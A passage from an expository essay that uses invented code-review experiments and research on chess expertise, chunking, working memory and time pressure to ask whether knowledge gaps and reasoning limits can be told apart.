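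Not everyone accepts Lewontin's criticism of such percentages in genetics. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, suggests that Lewontin and one of his opponents, Neven Sesardic, have different concepts of genetic causation and different purposes. A manager deciding what help to provide, though, needs to predict what an intervention would do, and variance percentages are a poor guide to that under any concept of causation.

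### Counting reviewers by type

It does make sense to ask what share of the reviewers had each of the five types of miss, because these shares count people and can be added up. The four detection rates don't determine all of the shares, but they narrow the possibilities considerably.

Assume again, for now, that neither kind of help ever does harm. Then the 0.10 who catch it unaided would catch it in every condition. Let K be the share of reviewers whose miss only knowledge would fix, T the share for only time, E the share for either, and B the share who need both together. The reference material alone helps the K and E reviewers, the hour alone helps the T and E reviewers, and the two together help everyone in these four groups:

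K + E = 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10

T + E = 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05

K + T + E + B = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60

Subtracting the top two lines from the last leaves B − E = 0.45. We get the same number directly from the detection rates, as 0.70 − 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.10, which statisticians call the interaction contrast. So the contrast equals the share of reviewers who need both kinds of help minus the share whom either would help. The second equation shows that E can't be more than 0.05, so B must lie between 0.45 and 0.50. At the two extremes the reviewers divide up as follows:

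| Type of miss | Smallest possible E | Largest possible E |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed only by knowledge | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Fixed only by time | 0.05 | 0 |
| Fixed by either | 0 | 0.05 |
| Fixed only by both together | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Fixed by neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both columns produce the same four detection rates. Recruiting more reviewers would make the rates more precise, but we still could not tell which column was correct, because each reviewer would take part in only one condition.

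The range is narrow here because the hour does so little on its own, but it can be much wider. If the rates were 0.10 with no help, 0.40 with either kind and 0.70 with both, the effects would be additive and the contrast would be zero. A zero contrast shows only that B and E are equal, so some people may still need both kinds of help. In this case, the shared value of B and E could be anything from 0 to 0.30. The two kinds of help might work on entirely separate people, or half of those who benefit might need both while the other half need only one, and either would work. Additivity in a group is therefore weak evidence about how any of its members respond.

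The original range also depends on the assumption that help never does harm, which, as VanderWeele and Knol point out, data of this kind can't confirm. Without it, the smallest possible share of reviewers who catch the fault only when they have both kinds of help falls from 0.45 to 0.70 − 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the largest rises to 0.70. The lower figure is far-fetched, because it requires everyone who catches the fault unaided to miss it when given the reference material alone, and also when given the hour alone. If help leads only a few reviewers to dismiss correct suspicions, the original range widens only a little.

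### Interaction depends on the scale

Whether two causes interact at all can depend on how we measure their effects. Here is another invented experiment with the same four conditions:

| | No extra time | Extra hour |
|---|---|---|
| No reference material | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Reference material | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The reference material doubles the detection rate whether or not reviewers have the hour, and the hour triples it whether or not they have the reference material. Together they multiply it by six, so there is no interaction when effects are measured as ratios of detection rates. There is an interaction when they are measured as differences, because the reference material adds 0.10 without the hour and 0.30 with it, a contrast of 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.20. There is also an interaction in ratios of miss rates. The reference material reduces the miss rate from 0.90 to 0.80 without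 the hour, a cut of 11%, and from 0.70 to 0.40 with it, a cut of 43%. Two researchers using the same data would therefore disagree about whether knowledge and time interact if one reported ratios of detection and the other reported ratios of misses.

This holds beyond the chosen numbers. VanderWeele and Knol note that if two factors both affect the outcome and don't interact when effects are measured as differences, they must interact when effects are measured as ratios, and vice versa. So if we know only that two factors interact on some scale, we can conclude only that both have an effect.

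The direction of an interaction can also depend on whether the effects are expected to add or multiply. VanderWeele and Knol give lung cancer figures from a study published in 1986. The risk per 10,000 people was 11 for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 67 for non-smokers with it, 95 for smokers without it and 450 for smokers with it. If the two effects added, the last figure would be 151, and if they multiplied, it would be about 579. The combined risk is therefore higher than expected under addition but lower than expected under multiplication.

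Differences are the right scale for deciding where to put limited help. In the second experiment, a manager with 100 extra hours to give out would gain about 20 more detections by giving them to reviewers without the reference material, and about 40 by giving them to reviewers who have it. The ratios are equal, so if she compared only those, she would have no reason to prefer either group. If the rate with both kinds of help were 0.55 instead of 0.60, comparing ratios would lead her to choose the wrong group. An extra hour would multiply detection by 3 without the reference material and by only 2.75 with it, but would still add more detections among reviewers who have the material.

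Differences are also connected to the types of miss. By the same reasoning as before, between 0.20 and 0.30 of the reviewers in the second experiment need both kinds of help, even though the ratios show no interaction. This does not show that knowledge and reasoning affect each other inside the reviewer's head, because a task with two separate steps can produce the same result. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that develops in two independent stages, where one exposure makes the first stage more likely and another does the same for the second. Similarly, to catch the fault, a reviewer has to notice the suspicious lines and then trace what happens when two requests overlap. Suppose the reference material raises the chance of noticing from 0.40 to 0.80 but doesn't affect tracing, while the hour raises the chance of successful tracing from 0.25 to 0.75 but doesn't affect noticing. Multiplying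 the two chances gives 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, exactly the rates in the table.

An interaction appears on every scale when a factor helps in some circumstances and harms in others, or when it has no effect unless a second factor is present. For example, VanderWeele and Knol mention certain genetic variants that seem to raise the risk of lung cancer only in people who smoke. Similarly, if reference material left detection at 0.10 for hurried reviewers but raised it for those with an extra hour, there would be an interaction whether effects were measured as differences or ratios.

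## How stored knowledge makes deep reasoning possible

In the two-stage example, reference material helped reviewers notice suspicious lines but didn't help them trace. Research on experts suggests that knowledge usually helps with both. To follow an inference, a person has to keep its parts in mind, and how much she can keep in mind depends on what she has already learned.

Working memory holds only a few items. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the number at about seven, and later estimates are lower. But what counts as one item differs from person to person. Miller described a man learning Morse code who at first hears every dot and dash separately, then letters, and eventually whole words and phrases. His working memory still holds only a few items, but each is now a larger chunk.

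### Twelve operations or three patterns

Suppose the gift-card code is part of a longer program with twelve operations. The customer's phone sends the purchase, starts a timer, and sends the purchase again if no reply comes within five seconds. The server finds the card, reads its balance, checks that it covers the price, subtracts the price, and writes the new balance back. Then it records the order, notifies the warehouse, emails a receipt, and replies to the phone.

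A novice has to follow all twelve lines, then follow them again for a second request that runs at the same time. She can reread the code, but it doesn't show how far each request has got or what balance it has read. She has to remember that or write it down, and she may forget the first request's balance while she works out what the second one does.

An experienced reviewer sees three familiar patterns and knows what each can cause. A reply that comes only after all the work is done makes retries likely when the server is busy. A retry after a timeout can create two copies of one request, and an unprotected read and write can lose an update when two copies overlap.

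She can now combine them. Suppose a customer spends 30 euros from a card that holds 100, but the server is slow and the phone sends the purchase twice. If the two copies overlap, both read 100 and both write 70, so the warehouse sends two parcels for the price of one. If they don't overlap, the second copy reads 70 and writes 40, and the customer pays for two parcels after ordering one. The usual repair for a race condition is to lock the balance so that the second copy waits for the first. The lock prevents the free parcel, but then every repeated purchase charges the customer twice, so the server also has to recognise the second copy as a repeat.

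Each of these inferences is easy, and the novice could probably make any one of them if she still had the relevant facts in mind. If she has four places in working memory and fills each with one operation, she can consider four operations together. The expert's three patterns cover all twelve operations and leave a place free for a conclusion. The difference between the two women is that the expert has stored the patterns, but an observer who watched the novice lose track of the reasoning would call it a reasoning limit.

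### Chess positions seen for five seconds

The best-known evidence for chunks comes from chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters, unlike weaker players, could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of a real game, then set up as many pieces as possible on an empty board. The master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. The master found some of the positions confusing because they came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine quieter positions, the three players scored 81%, 49% and 33%.

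Chase and Simon then put the pieces on random squares. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master remembered more of a real position because he recognised parts of it, not because his memory was better in general.

To find out which parts, the researchers timed the players on videotape and treated any pause longer than two seconds as a boundary between chunks. Pieces placed in quick succession tended to defend each other, stand side by side, or share a colour or type. Between pieces separated by a long pause, most of these relations were about as common as expected by chance. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three highly familiar kinds, such as a chain of pawns. His first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner.

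One result went against the hypothesis that everyone can hold the same small number of chunks in short-term memory. The master recalled an average of 7.7 chunks, the amateur 5.7 and the beginner 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might have grouped his chunks into larger units, or might have worked out where some pieces must have stood rather than remembered them. With only three players, they could not tell which explanation was right.

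The result for random positions was also slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in every experiment except Chase and Simon's own. The advantage is small, about one extra piece for every 400 points on the Elo scale, where masters start at around 2200 and grandmasters at around 2500. On real positions, the same 400-point difference corresponds to about five extra pieces.

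On balance, this supports the chunking account. Someone who knows more patterns is more likely to find one that occurs by chance on a random board, and in Gobet and Simon's computer simulations, a program that had learned more chunks also recalled more of the random positions. The effect also appears outside chess. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* summarises an analysis by Sala and Gobet of 45 studies with 1,401 participants. Among programmers, expertise correlated at 0.36 with recall of programs whose lines had been shuffled.

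### Templates and long-term working memory

The chunking theory of 1973 had a more serious problem with speed. It assumed that a person needs about eight seconds to store a new chunk in long-term memory. What a player sees in five seconds should therefore stay in working memory, where a distracting task would erase it. But Neil Charness found in 1976 that distraction hardly reduced players' recall. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, showed players up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each. Players recalled a smaller percentage of the pieces as the number of boards rose, but the experts still remembered more pieces than the original theory allowed.

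Gobet and Simon proposed that a chunk grows into a template when a player meets it often. A template has a fixed core of pieces, plus slots for the details that vary from game to game. When the player sees a position of a known type, they retrieve the template and fill its slots, which takes far less time than building a new chunk.

Templates should be larger than the chunks reported in 1973 in *Perception in Chess*, where the number of pieces a player could hold in one hand limited the apparent size of a chunk. *Expert Chess Memory* repeated the experiment with a computer display and found that masters used substantially larger chunks. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, give averages of up to 17 pieces for masters and grandmasters. *Chunks in expert memory* reports that players usually replaced no more than three chunks. Short-term memory therefore seems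 to hold fewer chunks than Miller thought, but much larger ones.

A template is a kind of schema, and a schema gives a code reviewer a reason to look for a line that is missing. If she only traces the program line by line, she sees just the lines that are there. A schema for updating a shared value would have slots for where the program reads the value, how it changes it, where it writes it back, and what keeps other requests out in the meantime. In the gift-card program, the first three slots are filled and the last is empty.

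In 1995, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed another revision, long-term working memory. They argued that with practice, people learn to store new information from their field quickly in long-term memory and link it to cues they keep in mind, so they can retrieve it when needed. Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, describe an experiment in which a near-master heard a position move by move, without seeing a board. When asked about any square, the player could name the piece on it in about two seconds, in some cases faster than when looking at a board.

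Ericsson and Kintsch left many details open, which makes their theory hard to test. When Gobet turned it into a computer program in 2000, the program recalled anywhere from 10% to 100% of a position depending on its settings, though he may not have filled in the details as they would have. The choice between this theory and templates matters little for the reviewer's case, because on both accounts an expert can use far more information in her own field than a few places would hold, and only because of what she has learned there.

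### From remembering to looking ahead

The psychologist Dennis Holding objected to the theory that chess players choose moves by recognising patterns. He argued that recognising a pattern could at most suggest a first move, and that stronger players win because they search further ahead. Gobet and Simon reply that he misread the theory, in which recognition happens at every step of the search. When a player imagines making a move, she pictures the new position, and the patterns she recognises there suggest the next move.

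Gobet built this idea into a computer model called SEARCH, which he presented in 1997 in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*. The model estimates how far and how fast a player with a given number of chunks would look ahead, but it doesn't play chess itself. At each position it finds a move either by recognising a pattern, which is fast, or by applying general rules of thumb, which is slow. Imagining the move takes two seconds, and judging a position by rules of thumb takes ten. Meanwhile, the mental image of the board fades at a constant rate. A line of moves ends when the image becomes too blurred, when the model reaches an evaluation of the position, or when it finds no further move.

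A player who knows more patterns finds moves faster, and so can search deeper before the mental picture of the position fades. Suppose the picture lasts 30 seconds and each move takes two seconds to imagine. A player who takes one more second to find each move can look ten moves ahead, while a player who takes eight more seconds can look only three moves ahead. Of these figures, only the two seconds comes from the model. Templates also help the player restore parts of the picture that have faded.

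Depth in SEARCH rises as a power law of skill, with diminishing returns. If *N* is the number of chunks, depth is proportional to *N* raised to some power *b* between 0 and 1. With an illustrative *b* of 0.1, a player with ten times as many chunks would search only 26% deeper. The model is relevant to the reviewer's case because Gobet can make the simulated player think further ahead just by giving it more chunks, without improving its working memory or its method of reasoning.

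The evidence from real players is less clear. De Groot compared five grandmasters with five strong players and found that both groups searched to about the same depth. Gobet and Charness report that later samples, which included weaker players, did show differences. But when Charness followed one player for nine years, from average strength to international master level, he found no significant increase in depth. Diminishing returns could hide a small increase in a single player, or in easy positions where nobody needs to look far. When Gobet and Campitelli used complex positions, stronger players searched much deeper, and strong masters sometimes reached values ten times those of earlier studies. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found that depth also rose with skill in a simpler board game. These results fit SEARCH,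 but they can't show that patterns caused the extra depth, since players who improve may change in other ways. Experiments that vary thinking time or specialised knowledge address that question more directly.

Familiar patterns can also mislead a player. Pertti Saariluoma gave strong players positions that could be won by a familiar method or by a shorter, unusual one. According to Gobet and Charness, the players tended to choose the familiar method and miss the shorter win. A code reviewer might similarly recognise a standard piece of code and overlook the one way it differs from the standard. Knowledge would then have helped cause the miss, which is another reason to doubt the convenient assumption that a lesson never does harm.

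### Physics problems and unconventional programs

In physics, stored knowledge affects what kind of problem a person thinks she is solving. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked doctoral students and undergraduates to sort textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to put problems about inclined planes in one pile and problems about springs in another. The doctoral students sorted by physical principle, so they could put a problem about a block on a ramp with one about a weight on a spring if conservation of energy solved both.

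A student who starts from "this is about energy" has already made the most important choice and has few inferences left to make, while one who starts from "this is about a ramp" still has to search among all the equations that apply to ramps. If the second student runs out of time, her teacher could say either that she didn't reason far enough or that she didn't know what sort of problem it was. Sorting problems is a different task from solving them, though, so the study by itself doesn't show how much of the doctoral students' success at solving problems came from their categories.

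A 1984 study by Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich is closer to code review. They gave novice and advanced student programmers short programs with a line missing and asked them to fill it in. Some programs followed the usual conventions and others broke them, for example by storing the smallest of several numbers in a variable named "max". The advanced students did much better than the novices on the conventional programs, but on the unconventional ones they fell to nearly the novices' level. The researchers also asked professional programmers to recall programs after brief looks. The professionals remembered the key lines sooner when the program was conventional.

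The unconventional programs were legal, and anyone who knew the language could work out what they did by tracing them. The advanced students still knew the language and could still trace, but they could no longer use their patterns, much as the master couldn't when he saw a random board. Unlike a random board, though, a variable named "max" that holds a minimum is misleading, so the drop in scores probably overstates how much the students normally gained from convention.

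### The argument that the two can't be separated

These findings suggest an argument that knowledge and reasoning can't be separated, at least in experienced people:

1. A person can work with only a few items at once, and training in a field does little to raise that number.
2. A familiar pattern counts as one item, however many parts it has.
3. How far a person can carry an inference depends on how much of the problem she can keep in mind together.
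4. So how far she can reason in a given field depends on which patterns she has stored.
5. Apart from stored patterns, little else affects how far experienced people can reason in their field.
6. So an experienced evaluator's reasoning limit is really a knowledge deficit.

The first two premises have good support. Besides the chess results, Chase and Ericsson trained a student known as S.F., who could at first repeat about seven digits. S.F. was a runner and learned to group digits into running times. After at least 230 hours of practice, he could repeat almost 80 digits because his chunks had changed. The third premise is plausible for work done in the head but weaker for a reviewer with a pencil, who can write down the state of each request and continue, though more slowly.

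The fourth statement follows from the first three, and it is enough to make an experiment hard to interpret. If a lesson on race conditions teaches a reviewer a new pattern, she can also reason further about any program that contains the pattern. Her improvement still counts as an effect of knowledge under Woodward's conditions, but the experimenter can't infer from it that the reviewer's reasoning was already good enough before the lesson.

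One lesson could supply only a little of an expert's advantage. Gobet and Charness report simulations in which a program needed at least 300,000 chunks to reach grandmaster level. At eight seconds per chunk, storing that many would take more than 660 hours without a pause. Nobody has a comparable figure for code review, but giving a reviewer a page of reference material is clearly a different kind of treatment from a career spent reviewing code.

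The sixth statement is much stronger than the fourth and depends on the fifth. If people with the same stored patterns still differ in how far they can reason, some reasoning limits are not gaps in knowledge.

### What general ability adds

Ericsson has defended something close to the fifth premise. He argued that working-memory capacity and other general abilities matter early in training, but that expert performers gradually acquire ways to work around limits in these abilities. His critics Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues review the evidence, including some from their own experiments, in *Beyond Born versus Made* (2016). They measure working-memory capacity with tests such as remembering words while solving sums.

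In one of these experiments, 57 pianists, from beginners to professionals, played unfamiliar music at sight. Their reported deliberate practice accounted for 45% of the variance in performance, and working-memory capacity for a further 7%. Capacity made about as much difference to pianists with a lot of practice as to those with little, contrary to what Ericsson's view predicts. For the reasons Lewontin gave, the 7% describes differences within this group, not a share of any one pianist's skill. With only 57 pianists, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest interaction between practice and capacity.

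Results differed in other fields. Spatial ability helped people infer an area's geological structure from surface features only if they knew little geology. Working-memory capacity predicted pilots' situational awareness in flight only if they scored low on a test of skilled access to long-term memory. In chess, a study of 90 players found a correlation of 0.35 between intelligence and rating, while two studies of 25 and 30 players found almost none. Ericsson concluded that this literature had not yet established that general ability predicts how good an expert can become. Hambrick and colleagues think it does in some fields but not all.

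The simplest version of chunking predicts that extra working memory capacity helps experts more than novices, but the pianists showed no sign of this, and the geologists and pilots showed the opposite. The prediction assumes that an expert's chunks hold more than a novice's. If a novice's hold one operation each and an expert's hold four, an extra place in working memory lets the novice consider one more operation and the expert four more. The likely reason the prediction fails is that extra places stop helping once the whole problem fits, so a reviewer who has reduced twelve operations to three patterns may have no use for a fifth place.

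Hambrick and colleagues suggest, in what they acknowledge is a post hoc explanation, that knowledge can make up for limited working memory when the material stays the same, as a geological area does, but not when it keeps changing, as music does for a sight-reader. Code stays the same while someone reads it, so by this reasoning experienced reviewers should depend little on working memory. Yet among the mostly professional developers whom Baum and colleagues tested, those with more working memory capacity did somewhat better on defects that involved several parts of the code. Reviewers still have to imagine the program's state, which changes as the code runs.

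This evidence doesn't contradict the first four statements. It even presupposes some of them, since working memory capacity could hardly matter if it were unlimited. It counts against the fifth, but less decisively than the pianists' results suggest, because the researchers compared pianists with similar amounts of practice, not similar knowledge. Someone with a larger working memory may learn more patterns from each hour of practice, in which case her advantage would be in knowledge after all.

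An experiment by Robbins and colleagues avoids this objection because it compared how well chess players, from weak club members to a master, chose moves with and without a second task. Players of all skill levels chose much worse moves when the second task occupied the part of working memory that directs attention or the part that holds visual images. A distracting task can't remove patterns that a player has spent years storing, so the researchers seem to have restricted reasoning without creating a knowledge deficit. But Gobet and Simon note that such tasks also impair players' recall of positions, so a distracted master may be recognising fewer of the patterns he has stored.

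## Chess experiments on knowledge and search

A distracting task can't show how much pattern recognition and looking ahead each contribute to a chess master's play if it prevents both. Many researchers have restricted thinking more simply, by giving players less time. Recognising a familiar pattern takes a moment, while working through moves and replies, which they call search, takes much longer. Less time should therefore reduce search and leave recognition almost intact. If the moves are still nearly as good, recognition must account for most of their quality.

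Chess suits this research because players have numerical ratings and computer programs can judge their moves. Psychologists have been trying to separate knowledge from search in chess since at least 1946, probably longer than in any other skill. That year, de Groot wrote that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

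### Shortening the clock

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The roles of recognition processes and look-ahead search*, examined matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played four to eight members of a national team at once. He had much less time for each move than in a tournament, but he performed only slightly below his usual rating. Gobet and Simon concluded that, at this level, recognition plays a much larger part than looking ahead.

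Critics later complained that the paper left out how much Kasparov's results varied. Gobet (2003) supplied this information and added four more matches in an unpublished reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. Kasparov's median performance was 2682 Elo, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points. Luck could explain much of that spread, since each match had only a few games, but with results this varied, a small set of matches gives only a rough estimate of how much strength he lost.

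The loss was about 100 rating points. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) doubt that Kasparov would have called it slight. It would have moved him from first in the world to about tenth at the time of the matches, and to about sixtieth by the time they wrote. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 100 points higher than an opponent is expected to score 64% of the available points. Whether the loss is slight depends on the contrast, as with Northcott's farmer. It is small compared with the gap between a beginner and a champion, but large compared with the gaps between the best players.

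In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall asked two grandmasters to grade moves from speed games and normal games, and the grades were also only slightly lower for speed games. But the grades did not distinguish masters from much weaker club players in normal games, so they were unlikely to detect a moderate drop in move quality.

In 2003 the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a more objective measure, blunders identified by a chess program. They took six years of games from a tournament in Monaco where leading grandmasters played each other twice. One game was rapid, with less than 30 seconds per move on average. The other was played at about the same speed but blindfold, so neither player could see the position. They compared these with classical games between the same players, who then had about three minutes per move. The program searched all the games for blunders,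 generally moves it rated at least 1.5 pawns worse than its own choice. It found 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the classical games, 6.85 in the rapid games and 7.63 in the blindfold games. The classical games had reliably fewer blunders than either of the others, but the difference between rapid and blindfold games could have been chance.

### Two readings of the same figures

Chabris and Hearst called the loss from faster play "definite and substantial", and concluded that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet replied that the figures could equally support recognition. The players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5% more blunders. Blunders rose by less than a fifth of a percentage point as a share of all moves, or about one extra blunder every five or six games at the rapid games' average length of 49 moves a side. Gobet would have expected a larger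 increase if players relied mainly on search and the number of positions they examined fell in proportion to their time.

His more basic objection, which counts against both readings, was that no theory had predicted how many blunders a grandmaster should make with a sixth of the time, and nobody had counted weaker players' blunders for comparison. Without one or the other, he wrote, it is impossible to say whether the increase is large. If players rated 100 points lower made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, for example, we could say that rapid play weakens a grandmaster by about 100 points, at least in blunders.

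A rough calculation shows why his own reading needs such a prediction too. Suppose a player considers two moves at every turn, for herself and for her opponent. Each further half-move of looking ahead then doubles the number of positions she has to examine. With a sixth of the time she loses only

log 6 / log 2 ≈ 2.6 half-moves

of depth, and if she considers three moves at every turn, she loses only 1.6. So even someone who played by search alone might lose little from a much shorter clock. The Monaco games measure what the last minutes of thinking add, and the first half-minute of search may be worth far more. The same is true of Kasparov, who still had some time to think at each board.

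Less thinking time may also reduce pattern recognition. In Gobet's SEARCH model, players recognise patterns in the positions they imagine as well as in the one on the board, so a player who looks less far ahead also recognises fewer patterns. Chabris and Hearst wrote that extra time gives skilled players more opportunity both to recognise patterns and to analyse ahead, which Gobet called an obvious prediction of his model. Both sides accepted that changing the thinking time affects both recognition and search, although they disagreed about the conclusion.

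The blunder counts also have problems. Gobet pointed out that one blunder may make another more likely, that a few players may have made most of them, and that top-level games are often lost through small errors the count leaves out. The count also depends on the program used. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, analysed the same Monaco games with a stronger program and found 5% more blunders in the rapid games and 18% more in the blindfold games, which brought the rates to 7.21 and 9.02 per 1,000 moves. The difference between the two conditions became significant per move, but still not per game.

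In the Monaco tournaments of 2002 to 2007, the rates were 5.84 for rapid games and 8.42 for blindfold games, and the difference was significant on both measures. The finding that grandmasters play about as well without seeing the board therefore depended partly on the program used and the years studied. Jeremic and colleagues think rapid play improved because players had adjusted to the shorter games that the World Chess Federation introduced for most tournaments from 2000 onwards. The players at Monaco also had higher ratings by then. If practice was the reason, the effect of a short clock depends partly on training, and a single figure for it would soon be out of date.

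### Who gains from more time

Another approach is to test whether giving players less time narrows the gap between stronger and weaker ones. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) reasoned that if fast processes such as recognition account for much of the variation in skill, players who are strong in normal chess should also be strong in blitz, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. Restricting search should still reduce the differences between players, but less among the strongest, who would depend on search least.

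Van Harreveld and colleagues tested the idea that strong players depend more on fast processes than weak players do. In games from both an online chess server and world championship matches, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well when they had less time. They concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. But fast games may also be harder to predict because everyone makes more careless slips, such as putting a piece on the wrong square, which are caused by neither too little search nor a failure to recognise a pattern.

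In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) used a chess program to compare the move each player preferred at the start of deliberation with the move he preferred at the end. Both experts and less skilled players chose significantly better moves after deliberating, on easy problems as well as hard ones. This comparison doesn't depend on differences between players or on who won the game. However, all the problems were tactical and had a clear best move, and calculation is especially likely to help in such positions.

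How much time helps does seem to depend on the position. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, chose two positions that occur often in online games and collected more than 12,000 moves from each. They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate what search was worth. Let *m*₁ be the move Stockfish prefers when it searches to depth 1, and *m*₁₅ the move it prefers at depth 15. The value of search is then

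ΔU = U(*m*₁₅) − U(*m*₁),

where U is the estimated chance of winning after the move, judged by the deeper search. In one position Stockfish preferred the same move at both depths, so the value was zero. In the other it was about 0.15.

In the second position, players who had more time for the whole game chose better moves. Weaker players improved the most, while stronger players already moved well in the fastest games. In the first position, extra time made little difference to either group, even though weaker players chose worse moves than stronger ones and so had room to improve. Weaker players therefore seem to have lacked knowledge in the first position and time in the second.

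This is about as close as the clock studies come to separating the two causes, but it rests on only two positions. The players also chose their own time limits, and people who like one-minute games may differ from people who like fifteen-minute ones. Kuperwajs and colleagues mention another complication. In the simpler board game that van Opheusden and colleagues studied, players with more time per move planned further ahead but didn't play any better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

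### The same player inside and outside his speciality

Researchers can easily change a player's thinking time, but they can't quickly give him years of experience. They can instead compare players who have acquired different knowledge on their own. Many players specialise in certain openings, which are standard ways to begin a game, and each opening tends to lead to its own kinds of position. Two players with the same rating may therefore be familiar with very different kinds of position.

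Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, gave expert players with different specialities positions to remember and problems to solve, some from their own openings and some from outside them. On material from their own openings, the players performed at about the level of players one standard deviation stronger in general skill. *Inflexibility of Experts*, by the same three researchers, puts candidate masters (typical rating 2150) one standard deviation below masters (typical rating 2350). So a candidate master would perform roughly like a master on problems from his own opening.

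This comparison expresses the effect of specialised knowledge in units of general skill, which the Monaco games could not do. The specialists gained about 200 points and Kasparov lost about 100, but that ratio depends on how much the researchers happened to vary each factor, so it doesn't show that knowledge matters twice as much as time. Presumably, Kasparov would have lost more points against sixteen opponents, and the specialists would have gained fewer if they had taken up their openings only a month before.

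In the study, players also searched deeper and considered fewer alternatives inside their speciality than outside it. Knowing a type of position probably lets a player dismiss most moves at once and spend his time following the remaining ones further. Someone who watched him solve both kinds of problem without knowing his speciality might say that he reasoned more deeply on some days than on others.

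The full gain still counts as an effect of knowledge under Woodward's conditions, but the study doesn't show what the specialists would have gained if they had searched the same way on both kinds of problem. It's also unclear whether they could have, since they would have had to spend time on moves they already knew were bad.

Comparing a player with himself rules out many other explanations, because his working memory and general intelligence are the same on both kinds of problem. But he chose his own speciality, perhaps because it suited the way he thinks. He has also spent years practising calculation in those positions as well as storing patterns from them. To rule out these explanations, an experimenter would have to assign openings to players at random and follow them until they became experts.

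### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Knowledge can also make a player miss something he would otherwise have seen. Saariluoma's finding that strong players chose a familiar win over a shorter one suggested this. In one of his experiments, six players chose the best solution only 11% of the time. When he moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, 69% of a matched group found the best one. But he didn't test whether the players who missed the best solution could have found it themselves.

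In their first experiment, Bilalić and colleagues asked players to find the shortest win in a position that contained a smothered mate, a famous pattern in which White gives up the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's escape square. The smothered mate took five moves, but there was also a less familiar mate in three. Players had unlimited time, and all of them noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. All the grandmasters found the shorter mate, as did half of the international masters and 18% of the masters, but none of the candidate masters did. When the researchers then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the shorter mate found it.

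The second attempt gave these players extra time with almost the same position, which may have helped them. To avoid this problem, the researchers also showed the altered position to weaker players who had not seen the original. In a second experiment, they used four other tactical positions, each with a familiar good move and a less familiar better one. Each row of the table compares the percentage of experts who found the better solution with the percentage among players about three standard deviations weaker.

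| Experts, with the familiar solution available | Weaker players, without it | Smothered-mate position | Four other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| International masters (with grandmasters in the last column) | Class A | 50% and 63% | 92% and 91% |
| Masters | Class B | 18% and 13% | 69% and 66% |
| Candidate masters | Class C | 0% and 0% | 35% and 47% |

So the familiar solution reduced experts to roughly the level of players they would almost always beat. Other experts didn't expect this. Twelve of them saw both solutions to the smothered-mate position and guessed, on average, that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

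The candidate masters' misses are hard to blame on either missing knowledge or a lack of time. They could find the shorter mate when the familiar one was gone, and nobody had limited their time. They spent a median of eight seconds looking for something better and then stopped, while the grandmasters found the shorter mate after a median of seven seconds. The candidate masters did not complete the inferences they needed, so their misses literally fit the definition of a reasoning limit. But they stopped because they had recognised a good solution, which they could do only because of what they knew.

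A third experiment tested specialists within their speciality, where knowledge had given players an advantage of a whole standard deviation in the 2009 study. The twelve players specialised in one opening line. They knew a standard plan for it, and knew that the plan fails when a certain piece stands on a different square. Bilalić and colleagues showed them a position where the piece stood on that square but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and none of the seven other players did. Most of the players considered the plan and rejected it.

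These results are further evidence against the assumption that a lesson never does harm. A lesson about one fault could lead a reviewer to report a familiar but minor problem in the gift-card program and miss the race condition. The chess experiments don't prove that such lessons do harm overall, because the researchers changed the position and not what the players knew. Coaches teach the smothered mate to all young players, so a strong player who had never learned it would be hard to find. The familiar solution also harmed the strongest players least, so a short lesson might cause a miss that a longer course would prevent.

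A familiar solution also seems to do harm only when it is good enough to accept. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tracked players' eye movements and found support for the view that a familiar solution keeps attention on the features related to it. But when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved away. A player who sees that his first idea loses has a reason to keep looking, whereas the candidate masters had already found a forced win.

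### Whether the question is fruitless

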